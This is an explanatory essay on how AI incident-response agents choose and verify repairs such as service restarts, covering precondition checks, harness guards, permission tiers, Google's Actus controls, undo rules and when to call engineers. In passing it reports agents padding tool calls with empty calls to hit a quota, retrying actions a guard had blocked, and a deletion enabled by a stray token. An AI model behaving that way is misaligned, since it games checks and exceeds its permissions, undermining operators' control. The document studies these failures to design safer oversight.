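Developers can try to reward only the steps that helped. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the replay test. They take a successful attempt, remove one step and any later steps that are impossible without it, and run the rest again. If the task still succeeds, they label the removed steps redundant. They train a second model on these labels to judge steps during the agent's training.

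A 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 92.2% of simulated household tasks, compared with 78.1% after ordinary GRPO. On simulated shopping tasks, the figures were 71.9% and 58.3%. Successful shopping attempts took 5.2 steps on average, down from 12.6. Better credit explains only part of the improvement, because the method also trains the agent on shortened versions of its earlier attempts. Removing that training hurt performance more than removing the credit for single steps.

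Replay can't show whether a repair needed a step that only gathers information. Reading the cart service's settings doesn't change the system, so replaying the other commands without that step gives the same result, even if the agent found the missing address only by reading the settings. Wen and colleagues therefore count all information-gathering steps as necessary. This avoids marking useful checks as unnecessary, but it also counts listing healthy pods as necessary when the list reveals nothing about the cart.

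Other methods don't use replay. *SWE-MeM* (2026) excludes invalid or repetitive tool calls from what a coding agent learns from its successes. *StraTA* (2026) has the agent look back at each attempt and flag steps that neither contributed to success nor followed its plan. An agent that wrongly believes a restart fixed the service would presumably not flag the restart.

### Penalising waste and rewarding checks

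Penalizing unnecessary actions can reduce them and improve accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each tool call was needed and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one that wasn't. The search rate on the tagged arithmetic problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy on those problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Their judge needed only the question and the call, but a judge of restarts would also need the readings the agent had at the time.

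Penalties based only on the number of tool calls are risky. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) warns that a flat penalty punishes legitimate information-gathering on complex tasks, so it allows some extra calls before the penalty starts. According to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. For repairs, a penalty based on failed customer requests would penalize disruptive restarts but not reading the logs.

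There is much less evidence on rewarding checks. *TRCA* (2026) comes closest, with a method that scores each step partly on evidence, but no known experiment isolates the effect of rewarding an agent for verifying a repair. A fixed bonus for every check could produce pointless checks, just as the bonus for cropping images produced more cropping. Developers could instead reward an agent for reports that turn out to be right, for example by comparing its claim that the cart service works with a test purchase the next day. An agent that restarted the leaking service and declared it repaired would then lose reward, while one that reported a temporary fix would not.

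## Checking the system before acting

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The harness can block a restart until the agent has done a precondition check, which means reading the system's state to see whether a restart suits the fault. Related checks have made agents more accurate in simulated apps and reduced the damage they do in live test systems. No known study has measured whether such checks stop agents from restarting services that need a different repair.

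### Six steps for the cart service

Suppose the cart service is returning errors and the agent suspects a hung process. A precondition check could go like this:

1. The agent saves the recent logs and a thread dump, because a restart would erase the state that the dump records. It doesn't read the dump yet.
2. It writes down the suspected fault, which is that two parts of the cart process are waiting for each other.
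3. It states what a restart should change. Customers' requests, which now time out, should succeed within two minutes.
4. It names the readings that would rule out a restart as the repair. One is a thread dump in which requests are still moving. Another is a list of settings without the price service's address.
5. It reads the dump and the live settings.
6. If the dump shows the hang and the address is in place, it restarts the service. If the address is missing, it restores the address instead. If nothing has hung but memory is almost full, it can restart the service and report a stopgap.

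The agent names the decisive readings before it looks at them because otherwise it could adjust its doubts to fit what it finds. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure. Before any command that changes something, the paper's agent predicts the effect and lists specific ways the command could be wrong. It then tests each doubt with read-only commands. Any confirmed doubt blocks the action, but a doubt that only the action could settle does not.

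In this procedure, the agent looks for evidence against an action because a wrong action can pass every check for supporting evidence. In the researchers' example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the guests. It can confirm the amount and the guest list and still miss a message from a guest who cancelled.

On 417 difficult tasks in simulated apps, an agent using this procedure completed 84.7%, compared with 58.4% for an agent that acted without checking. The best competing method reached 69.8%. The researchers also varied the question and the order separately, with the model's extended reasoning switched off:

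| What the agent asks about an action | Doubts written down first | Doubts formed during the check |
|---|---|---|
| How could it be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors made almost no difference unless the agent had first committed to specific doubts. An instruction such as "check carefully before restarting" may therefore achieve much less than a form where the agent enters the reading that would rule out a restart.

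On three of the four models tested, the agent using this procedure completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the agent without checks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It blocked 54% of the actions it examined. Oh and colleagues compare blocks with task outcomes only for the action that ends a task, which the agent blocked in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. None of the tasks involved a service outage, in which every extra check makes customers wait longer.

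### Reasoning is no substitute for a reading

An agent can skip the fifth step without noticing if it already has a convincing picture of the system in its context. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026), reports that a model that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment instead of verifying them. It may then issue badly grounded commands or skip checks. Amazon Science's plainer account of the same research, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, adds that such assumptions are "often misaligned with the actual system state".

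The researchers treat this as part of a wider problem, the intent-execution gap, which is a mismatch between what the model is trying to do and what the harness does, or between what happened and what the harness reports back. For example, a model may try to change one line of code, but the harness changes every matching line. The harness may also shorten a long result and cut out the failed test that the model needed to see.

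Both kinds of mismatch could affect a restart. SRE-Marathon's "restart_pod" tool actually restarts all the pods in a deployment, the group of identical copies that runs a service. An agent trying to restart only one hung copy could easily misread the name. Gupta and colleagues shorten long results by removing the middle, since the end often shows whether a command worked. If the only message about the cart's missing address is halfway through a long log, the agent won't see it and may conclude that the settings are fine.

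The researchers told Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls so that they would look more often. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty calls to reach 50, so the researchers told them to use tools as much as possible instead. An agent required to make a set number of checks before a restart could also make empty checks to reach that number.

The claim about long reasoning comes from observations made while building an agent, not from an experiment that varied the amount of reasoning. Experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest that reasoning itself isn't the problem, since extended reasoning raised the unchecked agent's success rate on the difficult tasks from 48.0% to 58.4%. With their checking procedure and no extended reasoning, the rate reached 81.5%, so new readings helped much more than extra reasoning.

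Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, reports a different suggestion from Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agents at Amazon Web Services. Deoras wants agents to test their hypotheses in a sandbox, a controlled environment where mistakes do no harm. A sandbox would suit a change to the cart's code, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to restart the live service, because a fresh copy probably wouldn't contain the hung process.

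### When the system changes after the reading

A correct reading can also go out of date. While the agent is thinking, a colleague may restart the cart service or Kubernetes may replace the pod. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of the security risks of such changes, describes how agents normally assume that nothing has changed between checking a state and acting on it.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured what can go wrong between reading a system's records and acting on them. They had language models propose 16 kinds of operation, including restarting a failed job. The restart was allowed only if the job's status was still "failed", its data was intact, the rules permitted the action and nobody had already restarted it. Other programs changed the records in the meantime. Some changes made the action unsafe, and others, such as a new audit entry, were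 harmless.

In one test, 16 programs made changes at the same time, and the simulated agents paused for 0.3 seconds between reading a record and acting on it. Agents that relied on the old reading made an unsafe change in 66% of attempts. When the software read the record again just before acting, the rate was at most 0.2% in every setting tested. The records changed far more often than a typical cart service's would, but language models take much longer than 0.3 seconds to choose an action.

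Even a last-moment reading leaves a small gap before the action, and conditions can change in that gap. When the researchers forced every such change to happen there, the extra reading gave no protection. They fixed this by making the check part of the update, so that the database applied the update only if the conditions held at that instant. This produced no unsafe updates in 3,520 trials with the conditions the researchers had listed. A restart command usually can't check a thread dump in this way, so the agent should take its decisive reading as late as it can.

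A simpler guard compares version numbers and blocks the action if anything in the record has changed. It also prevented every unsafe change, but it blocked 80% of the actions after harmless changes, whereas the guard that checked the actual conditions blocked none. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that wrongly refusing an action is acceptable because the agent can recover from a refusal but not always from a bad action. That argument is good for deleting a database but weaker for a restart during an outage, because a wrong refusal prolongs the outage.

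The experiment also shows why the harness, rather than the model, should keep the reading. When the guard used the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. When it used the number the software recorded at the time of the reading, none did. The smaller models caused most of these errors. One of them, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 44% of its proposals. Larger models may copy numbers more reliably, but recording the number in software adds almost no overhead.

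What the agent learns from a refusal matters too. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often the models tried again anyway:

| What the model learned after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated reading | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current reading | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current reading | 5.2% |
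| Which condition had failed and its current value | 1.6% |

For the cart service, the message "restart refused: the price service's address is missing" should therefore work much better than "restart refused" alone. The agent also learns what to repair from the longer message.

All these guards depend on someone listing the right conditions. The researchers created five hazards outside their list, such as an expired approval, and the guard that checked the listed conditions let all five through. The conditions listed for a restart were also too general to show whether a restart was the right repair. A job can have the status "failed" because of a temporary problem or a missing setting, and the guard would permit a restart in both cases.

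### Seven permitted actions

Bindschaedler takes another approach, which is to limit what an agent can do to a running system. In the Alibaba records, where a typical restart affects eight services, one in a hundred affects 59 or more, and the maximum is 177. An agent with an unrestricted command line could trigger one of these with a single command. Bindschaedler's agents can't issue such commands and must build their plans from seven typed actions, meaning actions with a fixed form and declared effects:

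| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service before a disruption |
| RestoreTraffic | Sends the traffic back |
| CircuitBreak | Cuts off an unstable service that others depend on |
| RateLimit | Limits the number of requests |
| Scale | Adds or removes copies |
| RollbackConfig | Restores the previous settings |

Three agents running on GPT-4 diagnose the problem, write a plan and review it. A small trusted program, which Bindschaedler calls a microkernel, is the only part that can change the system. It checks that the agent has permission for each action, that the plan stays within the allowed group of services, and that the plan doesn't conflict with another one. If the program rejects a plan, it returns the reason, for example that the cart service is outside the group. The planning agent can then try again, up to three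 times.

Another algorithm works out the group from traces of recent requests. It starts with the service that shows the symptom and follows its calls to the services it depends on. Services that call each other in a loop have to restart together. The others restart in order, dependencies first, so that they are ready when their callers return. The plan must drain traffic from any service that more than 20 others call before restarting it. Groups can't exceed 30 services, a limit that 12% of the sampled Alibaba groups reached.

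The calculation takes milliseconds and uses current traffic, so it can pick up changes that a fixed list would miss. Its accuracy depends on how complete the traces are. In a test application with known connections, the groups included no wrong services, but they missed 6% of the services that belonged in them because the traces were incomplete. When a system records only half of its requests, the algorithm finds 46% of the connections.

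#### Less harm

Bindschaedler planted faults in two small applications, a social network with ten services and a hotel booking site with eight, and compared agents with and without these limits. An action counted as harmful if response times or error rates became more than 10% worse than in the minute before the agent acted and stayed that way for more than 30 seconds. The first five seconds after an action didn't count.

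| Test | Unrestricted tools | Typed actions | Typed actions and a reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100 incidents each | 77% harmful | 24% | 4% |
| Social network, live | 90% of 30 incidents | 0% of 30 | 0% of 50 |
| Hotel booking, live | Not tested | Not tested | 0% of 10 |

The live samples are small. With no harm in 30 incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, and with none in ten, as high as 31%. But the difference between 90% and zero on the social network is too large to be chance, so the limits clearly prevented a lot of damage there.

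They may not have prevented useless restarts, because the definition of harm doesn't count them. Restarting a cart service that lacks a setting leaves the error rate about as bad as before, so the restart counts as harmless. A restart that interrupts a working service for 20 seconds also counts as harmless. Bindschaedler tested five types of fault, including a broken network connection and a shortage of processing power, and lists four kinds of plan that agents could use against them, all of which include a restart. The results therefore show that the agents did little damage, but not that a restart was the right response to the fault.

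The design could support a proper precondition check, because each plan can include statements about the system that must be true when the program carries out the plan. An agent could attach "the price service's address is present" to a restart, for example. Bindschaedler doesn't report whether such statements improved the agents' choices. The seven actions also may not include the right repair. RollbackConfig would restore the address if the previous settings included it, but an agent couldn't add an address that had never been there.

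#### Thirteen seconds of delay

The three agents took about 13 seconds to diagnose, plan and review. This lengthened recovery from about 10 seconds to about 23 for services that Kubernetes restarts quickly by itself. For services that receive customers' requests directly, where Kubernetes took longer to detect the fault, recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agents and 75.1 without them.

Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how much time a wrong restart wastes. Suppose the cart service takes 90 seconds to restart, 30% of its incidents are caused by missing settings, and a 13-second check detects all of them. Restarting without checking wastes 90 seconds in each of those incidents, or 27 seconds averaged over all incidents, about twice as long as the check takes. The check saves time as long as missing settings cause more than about 14% of incidents. If the service restarts in ten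 seconds, a 13-second check can never save time, though it may still preserve evidence.

### Permission tiers

Another common control sorts an agent's tools into permission tiers, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. SRE-Marathon, in which agents repaired almost no faults under heavy load, has 19 tools. Tian and colleagues let agents use the ten read-only tools freely. Another tool only files reports. Seven others, including tools for rolling back changes, changing settings and patching code, require the agent to name an incident it has already reported. The restart tool is the only one that can change the running system without naming an incident.

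The tiers might encourage agents to restart a service even when a restart can't help. If the cart service lacks a setting, an agent has to report an incident before it can restore the address, but it can restart the service straight away. With 110 seconds to work, it might choose the restart because it's quicker.

Exempting restarts from the reported-incident requirement may not be why agents use them so often. Reporting an incident takes a single tool call, and some agents filed dozens of reports per turn while hardly acting. The program around ReAct also assigned every new alert to an incident before the model started work, so ReAct should usually have had an incident to name. Restarts were common in SREGym too, where agents worked from an ordinary command line. Tian and colleagues don't count restarts separately, so their results don't show whether the exemption matters. A test could run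 the same agents on the same faults twice, once with the current tiers and once with a reported incident required for restarts too.

The exemption is reasonable if the tiers are meant to limit damage, since a restart is usually less dangerous than a code patch. But naming an incident is weak evidence for any remedy. An agent can name a failing cart service as the incident and still choose a rollback unrelated to the cause. A tier that required the agent to name a suspected fault and a reading that supports it would be closer to a precondition check.

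### An agent that planned its checks and never acted

ORBIT, the SRE-Marathon agent that never changed the system, already had to do something like this. For every tool call, it had to name the task and incident the call served, the effect it expected, and the check that would confirm that effect. If it left something out, it got one chance to add it before its turn ended.

ORBIT differed from the other agents in several ways, any of which could explain its inaction, so the paperwork was not necessarily the cause. It could make at most ten decisions per turn and had to keep an agenda and a list of incidents up to date. With Kimi K2.5, it used its decisions for readings, reports and handing work to a second agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it passed repairs to an agent that was supposed to correct the source code but never submitted a patch. The number of reports per turn rose from about 13 to 152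 as the faults accumulated.

The experiments by Oh and colleagues make the two required statements a less likely explanation. Their agent also had to state an expected effect before each change, and it left fewer required changes undone than the agent that acted without checking. But it did not have a two-minute limit or face six simultaneous faults. Removing only the two required statements from ORBIT would be a direct test. Until someone does that, ORBIT is a reason to measure how often a checked agent acts at all, because an agent can avoid cargo-cult restarts by never restarting anything.

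### How Google controls agents in production

Google combines several of these controls. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where an agent handles a complex incident from beginning to end. AI Operator is at level 2 when it needs a person's approval and at level 3 when it handles minor incidents alone. Before an agent can move up a level, it has to perform well on incidents whose answers experts have confirmed.

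Google's system does much of its checking before anyone chooses a remedy. When an alert goes off, a separate group of agents that can't change anything spends about two minutes collecting measurements, recent changes and similar past incidents. The system uses this information to suggest a probable cause and ways to verify it. In a controlled comparison, giving human engineers such suggestions cut the average time to stop an incident's effects by 10%, so checking first can save time overall, at least for people.

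AI Operator can't carry out its chosen action directly. It sends a request to a control system called Actus, which runs these checks:

- The action must relate to an open incident, a rule that covers every request and not just the riskier ones.
- No other action in progress may conflict with it.
- A dry run must predict what the action would do without changing anything.
- The current risk must be acceptable. Moving traffic out of a cluster of machines may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the busiest time of day.

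If the risk is too high or the system is behaving unusually, Actus lowers the request from level 3 to level 2 and asks a person to approve it. Agents have no permanent access to production and receive only the permissions they need for a task. Limits on how often they can act should stop a runaway loop of restarts. Engineers can also pause every agent's actions at once with a "Red Button".

These rules would make it hard for an agent to repeat the PocketOS deletion, which depended on a stray token. They are less likely to stop a useless restart of the cart service, because the incident is open, nothing else is in progress, and a dry run would list the pods that will stop but not show that an address is missing.

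Google checks whether an agent's remedies suit the fault mainly before it lets the agent act on live systems. Every night it runs its agents on recent real incidents and counts a remedy as correct only if it matches the expected action exactly, down to the program and version. An agent that proposed a restart where engineers had needed a rollback would be marked wrong, even if the restart was harmless. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the scores or how often Actus refuses a request.

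## Checking the result, undoing the action and knowing when to stop

Even a well-chosen remedy can fail, so after acting, an agent needs to check the system's state to see whether the action worked (a postcondition check). It also needs a way to undo changes that didn't help and a limit on how long it may keep trying.

### Designing the check

The most useful check tests what users experience. In one test of Stratus, the SRE agent that Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, a service was running the wrong program. All the pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Before Stratus stops, it checks that the alert has cleared, that requests succeed and that the components are healthy. Because requests were failing, it went back to work. It found the wrong program and corrected it, and then all 120 test requests succeeded.

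The agent also needs readings from just before the action. Suppose 2% of cart requests fail after a restart. If 40% failed before it, the restart may have helped, but if 2% failed then too, nothing has changed. When several copies of the service fail in the same way, the agent can restart one and leave the others alone for a few minutes. If they all recover together, something other than the restart ended the problem.

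Something other than the acting agent should judge the result. *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Washington system in which one agent makes repairs and another, the health judge, tests them. The judge sends requests through the whole application and writes the tests itself if none exist. If the application is still broken, the judge summarises what the repair agent tried, and a new repair agent starts from that summary. The paper doesn't compare this system with an agent that judges its own repairs, so the benefit of a separate judge is unknown.

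### How long to wait

The right waiting time depends on how fast the fault could return. With the same figures as before (one kilobyte leaked per request, two gigabytes to spare and 600 requests a second), the cart service's leak develops like this:

| Time after the restart | Requests handled | Spare memory used | Customers' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36,000 | 2% | Succeed |
| 20 minutes | 720,000 | 36% | Succeed |
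| 56 minutes | 2 million | 100% | Fail |

A check one minute after the restart passes because the service does work at that point. A memory reading wouldn't help much then either, since a healthy program also uses more memory while its cache refills. After 20 minutes the cache has probably settled. If memory use is still growing by 36 megabytes a minute, the agent can calculate that the remaining memory will last about 36 minutes. At night, when requests arrive more slowly, the same growth takes ten times as long, so the agent should count requests instead of minutes.

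For any fault that uses something up:

time until the fault returns = spare capacity ÷ rate of use

A remedy can change how long a fault takes to reappear. Li and colleagues report that their system sometimes relaxed a resource limit instead of fixing a memory leak. If an agent doubled the cart service's spare memory, the leak would take 111 minutes to fill it, and a check planned for the sixtieth minute would pass despite the leak.

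If a hang occurs at random, once every *m* days on average, the chance of seeing none for *t* days without a fix is e^(−t/m). This falls to 5% only when *t* is about three times *m*, so for a weekly hang the agent would have to wait about three weeks. That is usually too long to keep an incident open, but the agent can report that service is back and leave the bug open.

Some repairs can be checked after a short wait. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an incident in which about 44 software tests stopped running after someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that activates a piece of code. Claude traced the problem to the flag, and an engineer had a colleague switch it back. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was normal. The fault would return only if someone turned the flag on again. In a published log of a Stratus run,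 the check starts 15 seconds after the agent submits its work, which may be long enough for a corrected setting but is far too soon to tell whether a leak is fixed.

### Preparing to undo an action

An agent often has to prepare to undo an action before taking it, because the action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) divides every tool into three parts: one saves what a reversal would need, one acts and one reverses the action. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy of the database's structure and contents. A sent email or a payment cannot be undone, so the software delays these actions until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

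A restart can't truly be undone. Bindschaedler limited agents to seven typed actions and paired most of them with an action that reverses it, such as removing the copies an agent has added. The only recovery listed for a restart is to run it again, which doesn't restore the memory the first one wiped.

An agent may also be unsure whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026) tests this with 12 workflows that break off after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent has to check the system before repeating or reversing the change.

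### Stratus and its no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues built Stratus around a rule for deciding when to undo. It relies on a number that describes how bad the system's state is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that the operator chooses. A service agreement is a promise about performance, such as a maximum response time. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

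Stratus uses separate agents to detect, diagnose, repair and undo. The repair agent records the system's state, carries out a plan and measures severity again. Then it applies this rule:

keep the changes if severity after ≤ severity before; otherwise undo them

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. It depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
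- An undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each plan has a maximum length, which they set at 20 commands.

The guarantee is that, between plans, severity never exceeds its starting level, *b*. The proof is by induction. Severity starts at *b*. If it is at most *b* before a step, it is still at most *b* afterwards, because reading the system changes nothing, a plan the agent keeps hasn't raised severity, and undoing a plan restores the previous state.

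In one worked example, severity starts at 15. The agent stops a service, gives it a faulty version of its program and starts three copies. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so Stratus undoes the plan and severity returns to 15. The rule allows severity to rise temporarily during a plan. In another example, moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and Stratus keeps the change.

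Customers still experience the 24 and the 30, because the guarantee covers only the times between plans. The proof also assumes that the system stays the same unless an agent changes it, but a leaking service gets worse on its own. The rule can therefore limit lasting damage caused by the agent, but it can't stop an outage from growing.

Stratus saves the state of each object before changing it and undoes changes in reverse order. It blocks some destructive commands and makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that a perfect undo isn't always practical, especially for an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems.

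#### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers tested Stratus with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and also ran versions without undo or retries.

| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Stratus, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved nine problems with undo and three without it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that failed attempts left the system harder to repair. Stratus was slower than the best other agent, averaging 812 seconds per problem compared with 223.

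Undo made no difference on ITBench. Eight of Stratus's nine successes were on problems that pod restarts can clear without a repair, so the 50% success rate is a poor measure of its ability to repair persistent faults.

#### Later results

Stratus had the highest repair rate in SREGym in 2026, at 78.5% with the newer model Sonnet 4.6. Clark and colleagues credit its undo-and-retry mechanism, but Claude Code, which lacks Stratus's undo agent, reached 75.6% with the same model. When the researchers added harmless disturbances, Stratus fell to 61.1% while Claude Code scored 76.3%. Stratus may have dropped because a disturbance during a good repair raises severity and makes it undo the repair. Clark and colleagues didn't test Stratus without undo, so it is unclear how much undo contributes to its repair rate.

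Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that the software company Cognition's own agent diagnosed and repaired every problem in their SREGym evaluation in October 2026. Their chart labels the evaluation "SREGym-Lite". They argue that elaborate specialised machinery becomes less useful as models improve. Undo may likewise matter less for a strong agent's success rate, but it would still limit the damage when that agent is wrong.

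### Why a useless restart passes the rule

Stratus's rule keeps any change that doesn't raise severity, including changes that achieve nothing. Suppose the cart service lacks the price service's address, which causes one alert and one broken service agreement. With every weight set to 1, severity is 2. After a restart it is still 2, so the rule accepts the restart.

Stratus can accept a plan without declaring the service repaired, and it would continue because its test requests would still fail. The leaking service is a more serious problem because a restart cuts severity from 2 to 0 and every test passes, so Stratus would stop with the leak still there.

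The severity measure can also miss a change for the worse. It counts alerts regardless of how bad each one is, so severity might stay at 2 while the share of failed requests rises from 20% to 90%. Silencing an alert could even lower the measured severity.

A stricter rule would demand a lasting improvement:

repaired if severity ≤ severity before − d at every reading until the waiting time ends

Here *d* is the smallest improvement that counts, and it should be larger than the system's normal fluctuations. The readings begin after the service has started. A useless restart fails this rule immediately, and the leak fails it after 56 minutes.

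The stricter rule would also reject some good actions. The metastable SREGym failure needs a corrected setting and then a restart. Correcting the setting might bring no visible improvement by itself, and an agent that then undid the correction would remove half of the repair. The same could happen when two faults cause the same errors and the agent has fixed only one. An unrelated fault during the wait could also make a good repair look like a failure. The rule also rejects restarting the leaking service as a repair, although the restart gives customers 56 minutes of working carts.

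These mistakes do less harm if the agent decides separately whether to keep a change and whether to close the incident. Stratus's rule is reasonable for keeping a change, and the stricter rule is better for closing the incident. The long wait has to come after the plan anyway, because Stratus lets only one agent change the system at a time, and an agent that held that right for an hour would block every other repair.

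### Limits on attempts

An agent can fail to repair a fault because it makes too few attempts. Stratus can retry up to nine times. In AIOpsLab it retried at least once in more than 80% of the repair problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. In a separate test that also included detection and diagnosis, its success rate rose from zero with three steps to 54% with ten, and hardly changed beyond 15 steps.

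A single limit on the total number of attempts is crude, because some attempts are more likely to work than others. A second restart of the cart service has at most a 7% chance of working if nothing has changed since the first, so one restart is usually enough. Reading the settings and then restoring a missing one is far more promising. The agent also needs a time limit, and it should stop at once if its actions have made things worse and it can't undo them.

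An agent doesn't have to reach its limit on attempts before calling for help. Suppose each attempt takes three minutes and an engineer needs ten minutes to join. If the agent calls after three failed attempts, the engineer joins after 19 minutes. If it calls after the first failure and keeps working, the engineer joins after 13. The drawback is that the call is unnecessary whenever a later attempt succeeds.

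When the engineer arrives, the agent should stop changing the system and hand over its evidence: the readings before and after each action, any changes still in place, the saved thread dump and the causes it hasn't ruled out. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's Kiro team. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, an agent had posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence and a recommended next step. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a shortage of capacity, and the engineer on duty decided what to do.

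### Should agents respond first?

In 2026 engineers disagreed about whether an agent should deal with an incident before any person does. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies limit alerts because human attention is scarce, but that agents can investigate every alert, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane is building a product that does this.

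Some companies already work this way. Rachleff and colleagues report that Cognition's agent handled half of the incidents from start to finish at one customer, AngelList, but they don't report how many of those problems came back. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, says he is willing to let an agent respond to an incident first, though a person still reviews its fix.

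In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies to Tane. Hochstein expects agents to repair many incidents successfully but worries about a complex one that they can't handle. The agents might try several remedies and make the incident worse before a person gets involved. People would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and their behaviour all at once, perhaps while the agents were still acting.

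Other engineers have related concerns:

- Junghun Kim of the games company Krafton, in TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, considers actions that are hard to reverse too risky for an agent that can still misjudge an incident.
- Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, speaking as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds Claude very good at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation.
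- Engineers at PagerDuty, which sells incident software, warn that people will lose the easy incidents on which they learn.

The disagreement is mainly about whether an agent will recognise that it can't handle a case before it does damage. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising this in time. An undo rule and a limit on attempts would make Hochstein's scenario less likely, but they can't rule it out, because some actions can't be undone and a severity measure can miss the harm.

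There is little evidence from production use. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 language-model systems that help run online services, and only two could change a live service without new approval for each action. One was Stratus, which had only benchmark results, and the other had a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. Falling repair times at a company that uses agents are weak evidence that the agents work. Krafton cut its average from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Kim credits the company's response system, not AI.

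The case for letting agents investigate first is much stronger. A wrong analysis can mislead the engineer, but it doesn't interrupt the service. At Anthropic, Claude posts its first analysis of a failure in the company's software-testing systems a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens, and engineers review and merge its code fixes. In Somarouthu's team, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information.

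Darin Pope, a host of DevOps Paradox, describes the usual stages of giving software more autonomy. The software is first allowed to alert a person, then to restart or roll back when a known pattern appears, and only then to investigate. That order suits a small component that restarts in a second. Elsewhere, investigation should come first, because otherwise the software is allowed to restart a service before it can find out why the service failed.

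### A complete procedure

The following procedure combines the checks before and after an action. The limits of three actions and 15 minutes are only examples.

```
save the logs and a thread dump
before = user requests, memory, settings, alerts

repeat for at most 3 actions or 15 minutes:
    name a likely cause and a reading that would rule it out
    take the reading
    if it rules out the cause, try another cause
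    if no likely cause is left, hand over
    choose a remedy for the cause
    if it failed before and nothing has changed, hand over
    if it could destroy data, ask a person first
    prepare an undo if one exists
    act, then let the service start
    after = the same readings, taken by a separate checker

    if users are better off:
        report "restored, not confirmed"
        go to the late check
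    if users are worse off:
        undo the action if possible, then hand over
    if nothing has improved:
        undo the action unless it corrected a known error

hand over with all readings, actions and open causes

late check, once the fault has had time to show:
    if requests succeed and nothing is running out:
        report "repaired"
    otherwise:
        report "temporary fix" and hand over
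```

On the cart service's three faults, the procedure runs like this:

| Step | Hung process | Memory leak | Missing setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings before acting | Two parts wait for each other | Memory is nearly full | The price service's address is missing |
| Action | Restart | Restart | Restore the address |
| First test | Carts work | Carts work | Carts work |
| Late check after 720,000 requests | Memory is steady | Memory is still growing | The address is still in place |
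| Report | Repaired; bug still open | Temporary fix, about 36 minutes left | Repaired |

The procedure also limits the harm from a bad guess. Suppose the agent misreads the thread dump and restarts the service that lacks an address. The first test fails, and the agent can't choose another restart unless something has changed. It has to consider another cause, and it finds the missing address when it reads the settings, after only one useless restart.

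For the missing setting, the late check should cover the stored deployment template as well as the running service. Otherwise the address could disappear again the next time someone deploys the service.

### When checks become rituals

An agent could follow every step of this procedure without learning anything. On command-line tasks, as noted earlier, agents' own checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions. Adding a second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. If each checker misses 39% of failed repairs, 15% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 39% do when they always make the same mistakes.

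Two agents that read the same incomplete log could easily make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend checkers, including fixed programs, that use independent evidence. Stratus's request test works this way, since it counts failed requests regardless of the agent's diagnosis.

A fixed test can become a ritual too, for example if it still tests the cart page after a new version has moved the fault to the payment page. Engineers can check for this by running the test on a service they know is broken. They could remove the price service's address from a test copy, restart it and run the checker. If the checker approves the restart, it needs replacing. Li and colleagues plan an agent that creates faults with known fixes so that their system can practise on them, and the same faults could also test the health judge.

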